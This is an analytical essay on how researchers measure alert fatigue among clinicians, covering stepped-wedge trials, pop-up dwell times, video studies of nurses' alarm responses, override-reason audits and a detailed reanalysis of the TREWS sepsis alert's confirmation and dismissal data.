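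To find out whether more alerts cause more fatigue, researchers need to vary the number that each clinician or ward receives. A stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switch from silent to visible alerts in random order, partly does this. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes one such trial, SCREEN. According to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, 45 wards in five hospitals switch in nine groups of five over ten two-month periods, the first of which is a baseline.

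By the start of the ninth period, the first group of wards has had visible alerts for 14 months, the eighth group is just starting, and the ninth still has silent ones. Researchers could compare orders on all three at the same time of year. If the alert prompted more action in the eighth group than in the first, familiarity with the alert would be a likely cause. This would be an additional analysis, because SCREEN's main outcome is death in hospital within 90 days. Researchers would have to allow for the wards that hospitals converted for COVID-19 patients during the trial.

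Trials can also vary exposure by changing who gets the alert. Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, a copy of a public registry entry, describes a trial that divides 25,668 patients into four groups, in which the alert goes to nobody, the nurse, the prescribing clinician, or both. The main outcome, as Syfrah reproduces it, is whether the patient has a lactate test, two blood cultures and a new intravenous antimicrobial within three hours of the first alert. If alerting both people achieves no more than alerting one, the hospital could drop the duplicate alert. That result would not establish fatigue, because each person might have left the task to the other.

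Hospitals that will not hide alerts from staff can instead compare patients whose scores fall just above the threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as ill but trigger no alert. The review that summarises the septic-shock trial also covers a study by Gallo and colleagues, who made this comparison for a deterioration alert that called a nurse and a physician to a huddle. At the threshold, the alert and huddle were associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients whose care had to be escalated. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, so it is weak evidence of how staff respond to the highest scores, where a missed alert could do the most harm.

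## Response time and whether the alert was read

A trial can show that an alert didn't change clinicians' orders, but not whether they closed it unread because of fatigue or read it and disagreed. Logs don't record whether clinicians read an alert, so researchers have timed clinicians' responses, filmed nurses, staged alerts in simulations and asked clinicians what they were thinking.

### Three clocks

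"Response time" can refer to three intervals. Dwell time runs from when an alert appears on the screen until it is closed. Time to acknowledgement runs from when the system sends the alert until someone clicks to acknowledge it. Time to clinical action runs from the alert to an order, a treatment or a visit to the bedside.

Suppose a sepsis alert fires at 2:00 p.m. The nurse opens the chart at 2:40, sees the pop-up and four seconds later clicks "will notify MD immediately". She calls the doctor, who orders antibiotics at 3:10. The dwell time is 4 seconds, the time to acknowledgement is 40 minutes and the time to clinical action is 70 minutes. The 40 minutes mainly reflect when she next needed the chart, and the same may be true of much of the 274-minute median for icons at the Mayo Clinic.

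Time to clinical action matters most to the patient, but it is the weakest evidence of whether the clinician read the alert. It can be negative, as in the Minnesota pilot, where providers had typically acted about six hours before the alert. An average time to action also leaves out the alerts that got no response, as the acknowledgement times at the Mayo Clinic did.

If a heavy load of alarms tires staff, they should take longer to acknowledge each one. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, using 396,011 bedside monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff acknowledged high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms in 132 seconds. The median rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour when the alarm was high-severity, and for every 4.8 when it was low-severity.

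The two busier departments averaged 120 alarms an hour. Doubling that rate would add about one second to the response time for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones, if the relationship held over that range. Staff under pressure seem to have let the less urgent alarms wait, which is consistent with good triage.

### Pop-ups closed within three seconds

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, introduced dwell time as a way to evaluate pop-ups and found a median of 8 seconds across 25,965 drug interaction alerts. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, cite that work as also finding that prescribers took 7 seconds over the more frequent alerts and 11 seconds over those that appeared only once. Repetition may have caused the difference, but the frequent alerts may also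 have been simpler or less serious.

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. The pop-ups went to 3,796 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants over 17 months.

| | Inpatient alerts | Outpatient alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | 2.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
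| Closed in under 2 seconds | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Closed in under 3 seconds | 67.4% | 38.8% |
| Closed in under 4 seconds | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Median viewing time per provider per month | 49 seconds | 28 seconds |

Across both settings, providers closed about 60 percent of the alerts in under three seconds. Khan and Schnipper give a figure of 71 hours a month for inpatient alerts in this health system, but they appear to have calculated it by multiplying the total viewing time by the inpatient share of alerts. The study's own inpatient total is 3,524 minutes, or 59 hours, which is four seconds per alert instead of five.

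Elias and colleagues argue that the median viewing time, less than a minute a month, is too short to be the cause of fatigue, and that interruption is a more likely cause. But the burden was very uneven. The 5 percent of providers with the most alerts saw 41 percent of the total and spent an average of 13 minutes a month on them.

If heavy exposure led people to close alerts faster, those providers should have had shorter dwell times. The study's totals imply that they spent about 4.7 seconds on each alert, compared with 4.9 seconds for everyone else. The similarity is weak evidence against an effect of exposure, because the two groups may have received different kinds of alert and a few very long dwell times can distort an average.

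Dwell time also depends on how much work closing the alert takes. Inpatient providers took just over 2 seconds when one click was enough, and 7.1 seconds when they had to type a reply or choose from a menu. Patient safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the others. Providers may have taken them more seriously, but these alerts were also rare (4.3 percent of firings) and more likely to require typing or a changed order. If a hospital compares dwell times for a sepsis pop-up that offers three answers and a reminder that has only a close button, the difference would mostly reflect the work needed to close each one.

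### Reflex or recognition

During the study, Duke introduced a new alert for outpatients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Providers had to explain the reading or say what they planned to do about it. The median dwell time was 10 seconds for the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there.

Providers may have stopped reading the alert, or they may have learned where to click and no longer needed to read the instructions. The levelling-off in response times fits both explanations. Providers who had stopped reading could get no faster than the clicks allowed, and those learning the form would stop getting faster once they knew it.

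*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, whose accounts support both explanations. One doctor said that the brain can process an alert of about ten words in three seconds, so a doctor can read all of a short alert and still close it quickly. Another described the whole thought process as "it's an ECG one, cancel". That doctor had recognised the type of alert but had not considered whether the patient needed an ECG.

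Researchers could tell whether clinicians close alerts by reflex or because they recognize them as unneeded by comparing response times for needed and unneeded alerts of the same type and layout. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 warnings about drug doses in kidney disease, 20 of them needed, and each doctor closes 80 within three seconds. The first quickly closes 78 of the 80 unneeded alerts and 2 of the 20 needed ones. The second quickly closes 64 of the unneeded alerts and 16 of the needed ones, or 80 percent of each. Their dwell times may look identical in a report, but only the first doctor's speed depends on whether the alert is needed. She must have either read enough to tell the alerts apart or known her patients well enough to do so without reading.

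Baysari and colleagues came close to this comparison in an experiment with 127 university students, most of whom probably had little clinical knowledge. Each student entered 60 drug orders in a training version of a hospital prescribing system. Alerts appeared on 10, 50 or 80 percent of the orders, depending on the student's group. Everyone then entered the same 20 additional orders, which triggered 10 alerts. The researchers said they were testing how easy the software was to use, so that the students would not pay special attention to the alerts.

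| Share of earlier orders with an alert | Median dwell time on the later alerts | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts closed the later ones about five seconds faster, with no significant loss of accuracy. Dwell time did not predict whether a response was correct. If fatigue is judged by whether people miss needed alerts, a hospital would have been wrong to treat these students' shorter times as fatigue.

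The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference to dwell time. Baysari and colleagues suggest this was because nobody told the students whether their responses were right, so they could not learn how reliable the alerts were. The researchers point out that doctors rarely get such feedback either. The students were more accurate when the right response was to override the alert than when it was to cancel the order, perhaps because overriding let them finish the task.

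Simulations let researchers decide in advance which alerts are needed. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2010) had physicians handle prepared alerts and then classified their errors by cause. The cause matters because cutting the number of alerts would not help a physician who reads a warning and misjudges the risk.

Simulations can also reveal the opposite mistake of following an alert without checking it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrongly withheld a safe medicine 56.9 percent more often when they received false alerts than when they received no alerts. Accepting an alert therefore doesn't prove that a clinician read it carefully. Error rates in a hospital may differ, though, because simulated patients can't come to harm and participants don't have other ward work to do.

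Comparing dwell times is less informative for predictive alerts because the text may not contain the information needed to judge the alert. A sepsis pop-up can show the same score for a septic patient and a dehydrated one. A nurse who reads every word might close both alerts in four seconds, then determine which patient is septic at the bedside or from the chart.

Audit logs record every screen a clinician opens, so they can show what the clinician looked at after an alert. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 non-interruptive alerts that primary care physicians had opened. The physicians went straight to the patient's record after 33.8 percent of these alerts. The share was 28.1 percent for alerts that only gave information and 54.8 percent for those that recommended a medication. When physicians did not go to the record, they kept the alert open for a median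 of 15 seconds, long enough to read a short message and decide that it required no action. The study could not count unopened alerts because its tracking began when a physician opened one.

### Filming nurses at the bedside

Video can capture bedside visits that don't appear in a log. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children for 210 hours at a US children's hospital. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras per room covered the monitor, the child, and the doors and windows. The researchers measured the time from each alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window.

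The researchers judged separately whether each alarm was valid and whether it was actionable. A valid alarm correctly identified the child's condition. An actionable alarm was valid and either led to an intervention or bedside consultation, or should have led to one but was missed or misread by staff. Without that last provision, an alarm that everyone ignored could not have counted as actionable.

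Valid alarms were often not actionable. In intensive care, 95.4 percent of heart rate alarms were valid but only 1.0 percent were actionable. Of all alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9 percent were actionable in intensive care and 1.0 percent on the ward.

A research assistant classified each alarm, and a physician then checked it. Judged against the physician's verdict, the assistants correctly identified 96.9 percent of the nonactionable alarms. If that rate held on the ward, an assistant working alone would have labelled about 44 nonactionable alarms as actionable, while only about 14 alarms were truly actionable. The second review was therefore essential, although a physician who can see the first verdict may be inclined to agree with it.

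The main analysis covered alarms of a potentially critical type that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Bonafide and colleagues grouped these alarms by the number of nonactionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours. The modelled time below comes from a curve fitted to all the delays, including the longest.

| Setting and earlier nonactionable alarms | Alarms timed | Median response | Time until nurses had answered 75% | Modelled response |
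|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled response time rose with exposure in both settings, which is what fatigue would produce. But on the ward, the median response time was shortest in the group with the most earlier alarms. The modelled time rose in that group because some responses took nearly an hour or longer. The group had only 58 alarms, so one or two children could account for most of the long waits.

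Sound judgment could also produce the pattern. Most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse outside the room could not judge the alarm from the message, so she had to rely on what she already knew about the child to decide whether to go and look. If the monitor had sounded 80 times in two hours because a baby kept kicking off a sensor, finishing another task first may have been reasonable.

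So few alarms on the ward were actionable that nearly all the slow responses must have been to alarms that required no action. The study therefore can't show how often tired nurses responded late to a child in danger. It was also too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the severity of the children's illness. Four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because they knew they were on camera.

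The same group then ran a larger study, which did adjust for such factors. It covered 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours in one inpatient unit, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where it took place. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives response times of 5.3 minutes for children in complex care and 11.1 minutes for other children.

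Bonafide and his colleagues concluded that nurses probably use such cues to judge whether an alarm is life-threatening before they see what set it off. Response times also grew by 15 percent with each hour of the shift, enough to more than double over six hours. The researchers took this as a sign of physical and mental fatigue, but a nurse can be tired late in a shift without having alarm fatigue. None of these findings relates response time to the number of earlier nonactionable alarms, so they don't confirm the pattern in the 2015 study.

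### Checking the reasons that clinicians give

Many record systems ask clinicians why they are overriding an alert. A reason that fits the patient suggests that the clinician read the alert, but she may have picked it from the menu just to continue.

Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, checked one override reason, "inaccurate warning", against patients' charts in six intensive care units at an academic hospital. Providers could choose from up to six reasons or give none, and they chose this one for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Two reviewers examined the 93 of these that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions.

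| Alert type | Overrides marked "inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The 83 percent for allergy alerts may be weak evidence that doctors had read them. In the earlier Boston study of inpatients, reviewers judged 96.5 percent of allergy overrides appropriate. If the rate was similar here, a doctor who clicked "inaccurate warning" without reading would have been right at least 83 percent of the time. Override reasons are good evidence of reading only if they fit the patient more often than reasons chosen without reading would.

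The zero for interaction alerts is not clear evidence of carelessness either. The reviewers judged an override inappropriate if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely, so hardly any interaction warning could count as inaccurate. Doctors may have meant that close monitoring in intensive care made the combination safe. The sample is also unusual, since only 22 of the 493 providers who overrode alerts chose this reason.

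Reviewers can check some override reasons against the chart later. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many reasons committed the clinician to a future step, such as lowering a dose or ordering a test. If a doctor says she will monitor a patient's potassium and nobody measures it, the chart will show that the test wasn't done, but not whether she forgot or never intended to do it. Other reasons on the menus had nothing to do with drug interactions, so a clinician may have given a poor reason because the options were poor.

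One junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues said that having to give a reason made people at least skim the alert. Another said that nobody had explained the options, so "you just choose something that makes sense".

Sepsis alerts can leave clinicians with no accurate response to choose. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a rule-based alert at Penn State's hospital in Hershey, Pennsylvania. Doctors could attribute the patient's signs to something other than infection, to recent surgery or to planned comfort care, but they could not record that treatment was already under way. Among 67 trainees who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful, 69 percent said the alert was redundant because they were already treating the patient. Many of them had presumably opened the chart without answering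 the alert, which looked the same in the log as inattention.

### Interviews, surveys and workload scales

Clinicians can describe thoughts that leave no record, but asking them whether they feel fatigued can be misleading. Newton and colleagues identified three ways in which alert fatigue occurred. Some alerts went unnoticed, some got a quick response based on a mental shortcut, and some took a lot of effort to interpret. Doctors often did not feel fatigued by the alerts they dismissed with a shortcut, even though they might miss the content of those alerts. They did feel fatigued by the alerts that were hard to interpret. A survey could therefore record more fatigue among doctors who read their alerts than among those who have stopped reading them.

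The interviews also revealed causes of some overrides other than fatigue or clinical judgment. When an alert went to a whole team, doctors gave it lower priority because it was "everyone's job". Some alerts appeared when a doctor had opened the chart for another purpose. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that someone entering orders quickly might pay less attention to an alert and click through it. Showing the alert at a better time might help in such cases, even if the number of alerts stayed the same.

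Hijjawi and Ssentongo invited 673 trainees to take a survey in March 2022, and 92 responded. Of the 80 who knew about the sepsis alert, 50 (62.5 percent) reported that excessive alerting caused alert fatigue. Those 50 make up only 7 percent of the trainees invited, and people annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to reply. About 13 of the 80 were paediatric trainees, who would rarely have seen the alert because it fires only for adults.

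The survey item also combined the number of alerts with the fatigue they supposedly caused, so trainees who found the alert too frequent could not say so without also reporting fatigue. Their more specific complaints are more useful. Among the 67 trainees who gave reasons for finding the tools unhelpful, 75 percent said that alerts fired for patients who did not have sepsis. If they were right, many of their overrides were justified. Of the trainees who knew about the alert, 45 percent did not know how to suppress it, so some of the repeats that annoyed them may have been avoidable.

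The questions on workload scales are about effort, not alerts. On the best-known scale, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers could use it to compare two designs of the same alert or to test whether removing alerts makes a shift feel easier. They could learn little about alerts from a single score on a busy ward, because the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed also dealt with pagers, emails, phone calls and colleagues asking for help.

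The workload score could even improve as fatigue gets worse. Newton and colleagues suggest that quick overrides may protect doctors from overload. A doctor who stops reading alerts saves effort, so she may report a lighter workload while missing more of the alerts her patients need.

Researchers can check self-reports against behaviour by collecting both from the same staff. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) combines a questionnaire with video of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. An interviewer could also stop a clinician soon after she closes a pop-up alert and ask what it said and why she closed it. If she can name the patient and the reason for the alert, she probably read it. The interviews would have to be rare and unannounced, because a clinician who expects to be questioned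 will read more carefully than usual.

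## Dismissals checked against later diagnoses: the TREWS sepsis alert

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, records whether the clinician thinks the patient has sepsis. Typical alert logs don't include this judgment, which researchers can later compare with the patient's diagnosis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C., area. The detailed counts come from the study's preprint, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (2021).

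The model estimates a patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and medical history. It does not use antibiotics as an input, so it cannot simply detect that a doctor has already begun treatment. The developers set the threshold at each hospital to catch 80 percent of past sepsis cases.

TREWS displays an alert as an icon in the patient list, without interrupting anyone. A physician or advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, can click the icon to see the patient's risk, the factors behind it and the treatment given so far. The clinician can confirm, dismiss or pause the alert, and can order treatment from the same page. Henry and colleagues counted an alert as evaluated if the clinician confirmed or dismissed it.

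### Unconfirmed alerts and ignored alerts

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. The researchers later identified sepsis in 9,805 visits, of which TREWS had flagged 8,033 (82 percent). Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those they evaluated, or about 34 percent of all alerts. The preprint also gives counts for comparing the clinicians' evaluations with the later diagnoses.

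| Clinician's answer | Sepsis identified later | No sepsis identified later | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Never evaluated | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

Clinicians dismissed 62 percent of the alerts they evaluated, each time recording a judgment that the patient did not have sepsis, so these alerts were not ignored. The later diagnosis agreed with 87 percent of those judgments. Ignored alerts would be in the "never evaluated" row, which contains 11 percent of all alerts, though clinicians may have examined or treated some of those patients without using the TREWS page.

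Clinicians overrode 66 percent of TREWS alerts suggesting that the patient had sepsis, but only 11 percent of those that just called for an evaluation.

The counts imply a positive predictive value of 25 percent. If clinicians' answers had always matched the later diagnosis, they would have overridden 75 percent of alerts, more than the actual 66 percent. Nearly half of the alerts that clinicians confirmed were for patients in whom the researchers found no sepsis. Clinicians may have confirmed these alerts out of caution or because they trusted the system too readily. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

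The preprint describes the alert's precision as high because clinicians confirmed more than a third of the alerts they evaluated. But those clinicians had just read the alert, so their confirmation is not an independent check on it. The preprint also compares this precision with 2.4 percent for the first Epic model, a figure that counts only sepsis within 24 hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, gives the Epic model a positive predictive value of 12 percent, which is a fairer comparison with the 25 percent for TREWS.

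A clinician can log an evaluation without thinking about the patient, since "dismiss" takes only a click. But clinicians confirmed 71 percent of the evaluated alerts for patients with sepsis and 25 percent of the others, so they were not clicking at random. Their *d′* was about 1.2 if later sepsis stands in for need.

Clinicians who answered quickly were no less accurate than those who answered slowly. Those who answered within an hour confirmed 73 percent of alerts for patients with sepsis and 24 percent of alerts for patients without it. Those who took more than six hours confirmed 63 and 28 percent, respectively. Clinicians may have answered the easier cases first, but these figures are no reason to treat a fast response to this alert as careless.

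The 89 percent is also a share of hospital visits, not of all alerts, so it is not comparable with the 13 percent of Epic alerts that staff acknowledged at Yale. TREWS also did not place a heavy burden on individual clinicians. The 1,965 who used it entered an average of 14 evaluations each over up to two years.

Hospitals also worked hard to get staff to use TREWS. Educators met clinicians before the launch, each site had clinical champions, and the deployment team tracked use by unit through weekly emails. This support may help explain why clinicians answered a passive icon so often, while clinicians at the Mayo Clinic acknowledged only 3 percent of theirs.

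### Dismissals of patients who had sepsis

Clinicians dismissed 2,215 alerts for patients whom the researchers later classed as septic. Henry and colleagues narrowed this group in three steps to study which dismissals might have been mistakes.

The researchers first kept only patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and then received antibiotics within 24 hours. This left 3,775 patients, for whom the alert could plausibly have affected treatment. They then kept those whose alert a clinician had evaluated within three hours. Finally, to exclude people who probably never had a serious infection, they required at least four days of antibiotics, or antibiotics until the patient died or left for a hospice or another acute care hospital. Clinicians had confirmed the alert for 1,751 of the remaining 2,463 patients and dismissed it for 712 (29 percent).

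The table gives adjusted risk ratios, which compare patients with and without each factor while holding the other factors constant. A ratio of 1.22 means the response was 22 percent more likely. The evaluation column covers all 3,775 patients, and the dismissal column covers 2,463.

| Factor | Evaluation within 3 hours (95% confidence interval) | Dismissal (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
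| Few typical signs of sepsis | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 1.28 (1.06–1.45) |
| High severity of acute illness | 0.97 (0.94–1.01) | 1.46 (1.28–1.66) |
| Patient older than 70 | 1.06 (1.03–1.10) | 0.69 (0.60–0.75) |
| Emergency department clinician | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
| Clinician evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |
| Many TREWS alerts in the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
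| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |

The patient's condition mattered little to whether clinicians evaluated an alert promptly, but more to what they decided. They were more likely to dismiss alerts for severely ill patients, whose other problems could have explained the same abnormal results. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with at most one of three typical signs: raised lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature. This last finding is less certain because it appeared only after adjustment (the unadjusted ratio was 1.01).

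These associations seem to reflect diagnostic difficulty more than inattention. Clinicians who dismissed alerts without reading them would have no reason to dismiss them more often for the patients whose sepsis was hardest to recognise.

The higher dismissal rate in the evening is harder to explain. Henry and colleagues suggest busy clinicians may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to complete the documentation. But dismissals were no more common when a unit had just admitted many patients (ratio 0.98). Evening staff may also know their patients less well, or prefer to leave an uncertain diagnosis to the day team.

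Emergency clinicians were about half as likely as others to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis. They consult the record system often and follow set protocols for sepsis, and their patients may be easier to diagnose than patients recovering from surgery on a ward, so the difference doesn't establish that ward clinicians were more fatigued.

### Whether the diagnosis was knowable

A later diagnosis does not show that a dismissal was wrong at the time. Clinicians responding to a TREWS alert judge whether the patient has sepsis *now*. Suppose TREWS flags a woman at 10 a.m. whose temperature and white cell count are normal, and her doctor examines her and dismisses the alert. At 8 p.m. she develops a fever, and a colleague orders cultures and antibiotics. The alert was a correct warning, but the doctor may also have been right that she did not have sepsis at 10 a.m.

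The researchers classed patients as septic if signs of suspected infection and organ dysfunction occurred within 48 hours of each other. The 712 dismissals could therefore include many cases like hers. Requiring a long course of antibiotics makes it more likely that the infection was real, but not that anyone could have recognised it at the time of the alert.

The standard can also hide mistaken dismissals. Like the one Wong and colleagues used for the Epic model, it relies partly on doctors' orders, so it can miss sepsis that nobody looked for. The requirement for antibiotics within 24 hours also excludes patients who were treated more than a day after the alert or not at all, and these are the patients a fatigued clinician would have harmed most.

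The number of mistaken dismissals could therefore be higher or lower than 712. Reviewing the charts in stages could narrow the range, but reviewers would also need to sample dismissed alerts for patients not classed as septic, where any uncounted mistakes would be.

TREWS avoided some of this uncertainty by alerting later. At the community hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians, the developers set it to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction, so that staff would have something to verify. The delay makes a dismissal easier to judge, but it also gives the team more time to recognise sepsis before the alert appears. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested trial evidence or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later proved to have sepsis. A hospital could provide that experience by telling clinicians what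 happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

### Earlier use and desensitization

Clinicians who had evaluated an alert in the previous 30 days were 22 percent more likely to evaluate a new one promptly. They were also 34 percent less likely to dismiss it when the patient had sepsis. If repeated exposure had desensitized them, one might expect the opposite.

However, the researchers measured earlier *use* of the alerts, not earlier exposure to them. If two doctors each received 20 alerts a month, and one always responded while the other never did, earlier use would predict their responses perfectly even though exposure had no effect on either. The doctor who never responded would count as having no recent experience even if she had seen hundreds of alerts, so a clinician who stopped responding because of fatigue would also count as inexperienced.

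Familiarity could still have helped. A doctor who has opened the page before knows where to click, and may have seen the alert identify a patient she would otherwise have missed. To separate the effect of familiarity from differences between clinicians, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians over time and compare their responses to, say, their fifth and fiftieth alerts.

The number of recent alerts in the unit is a better measure of exposure, and Henry and colleagues included it to look for fatigue. They classed the number as high when the unit had more than two TREWS alerts in the past 24 hours and more than its median. When the number was high, clinicians were 6 percent less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours. Overall, they evaluated 80 percent of the 3,775 alerts in that time, so the difference is about five percentage points.

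This is some of the more direct evidence on fatigue from predictive alerts, because the patients had sepsis and were not yet on antibiotics. The association is small, though, and a unit with many alerts probably also has many very sick patients. The researchers adjusted for new admissions, which capture only part of the workload. They counted alerts by unit, so some clinicians in a high-alert unit may have seen few themselves. The researchers also did not count pop-ups from other systems.

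Clinicians who received many alerts may have been slower to evaluate them, but they were not clearly more likely to dismiss sepsis when they did. Many alerts counted as unanswered may have been answered late, since clinicians eventually evaluated 95 percent of the alerts for patients with sepsis.

The overall rate of 89 percent rules out a widespread collapse in responses, but not a gradual decline. If the number of alerts stayed constant, a steady fall from 98 to 80 percent would also average 89 percent.

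### Earlier antibiotics and lower mortality

Among patients with sepsis, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95 percent confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. Henry and colleagues adjusted this figure for the patients' symptoms and severity of illness.

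As with the nurses' answers to COMPOSER, the alert may not have caused the difference, because doctors would give faster treatment to patients they judged septic even without an alert. A doctor might also order the antibiotics before clicking "confirm", in which case the confirmation could not have caused the order.

A difference of this size could arise solely because doctors confirm and treat obvious cases sooner. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with sepsis, 50 have obvious symptoms and get antibiotics one hour after the alert. The other 50 have subtle symptoms and get them after five hours. The alert changes none of these times. If doctors promptly confirm 40 of the obvious cases and 15 of the subtle ones, the average time to antibiotics is 2.1 hours for confirmed patients and 4.1 hours for the rest, a two-hour gap that the alert did not cause.

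The adjustment was meant to remove this kind of difference, but it barely changed the estimate from its unadjusted value of 1.90 hours. Either obvious cases explain little of the gap, or the data did not capture what made them obvious, such as how ill a patient looks, which a score built from laboratory results and vital signs cannot include.

The preprint also compares patients whose alerts clinicians evaluated within three hours, whatever the answer, with patients whose alerts they did not evaluate in that time. The adjusted difference was 1.12 hours. This comparison is more informative about engagement because the evaluated group includes dismissals. But a doctor who already has a patient's record open can easily both answer the alert and order antibiotics, so the difference may still not be an effect of TREWS.

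According to the same 2025 review, a companion study by Adams and colleagues covered more than 590,000 patient encounters and found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours.

Differences between the patients could also have contributed to this gap. In the preprint, clinicians were 46 percent more likely to dismiss alerts for severely ill patients, who are also more likely to die. The unconfirmed group would then have higher mortality even if confirming an alert saved nobody. Age works in the other direction, because clinicians were less likely to dismiss alerts for patients over 70. Adjustment can reduce the influence of both factors, but only to the extent that the severity score reflects how sick each patient was.

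Later accounts often describe these associations as effects. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, another 2025 review, credits TREWS with bringing antibiotics forward by 1.85 hours. The October 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, refers to a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". But every patient in the 1.85-hour comparison had an alert, so the figure measures a difference between clinicians' responses, not between hospitals with and without TREWS. Researchers could estimate the alert's effect by withholding it from randomly chosen patients, as those at Stanford did.

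The wider evidence gives little reason to assume a large benefit. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found no demonstrated effect of sepsis prediction tools on adults' care, length of stay or mortality. It rated the strength of the evidence as low or insufficient, so a benefit remains possible.

### The developers' financial interest

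Some of the researchers stand to gain if hospitals adopt TREWS. Johns Hopkins has licensed the technology to Bayesian Health, a company founded by Suchi Saria, a senior author of the study. The preprint discloses that Henry, Saria and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue, and that Saria and the university own equity in the company. The university reviewed and approved the arrangement. Public bodies and foundations funded the work. These financial interests don't make the counts wrong, but they are a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the analysis, particularly where the result depends on the choice of comparison group.

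Bayesian Health announced in May 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its sepsis monitor. In September, the company said the device had also qualified for a Medicare add-on payment, which helps hospitals pay for new technology.

HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports Johns Hopkins's claim that the tool has reduced deaths by nearly 20 percent in dozens of hospitals. The figure seems to restate the 2022 mortality association as a proven effect. HealthDay mentions lower death rates at hospitals that adopted the tool from 2023, including the Cleveland Clinic, but does not explain the method of comparison or report how often clinicians confirmed the alerts.

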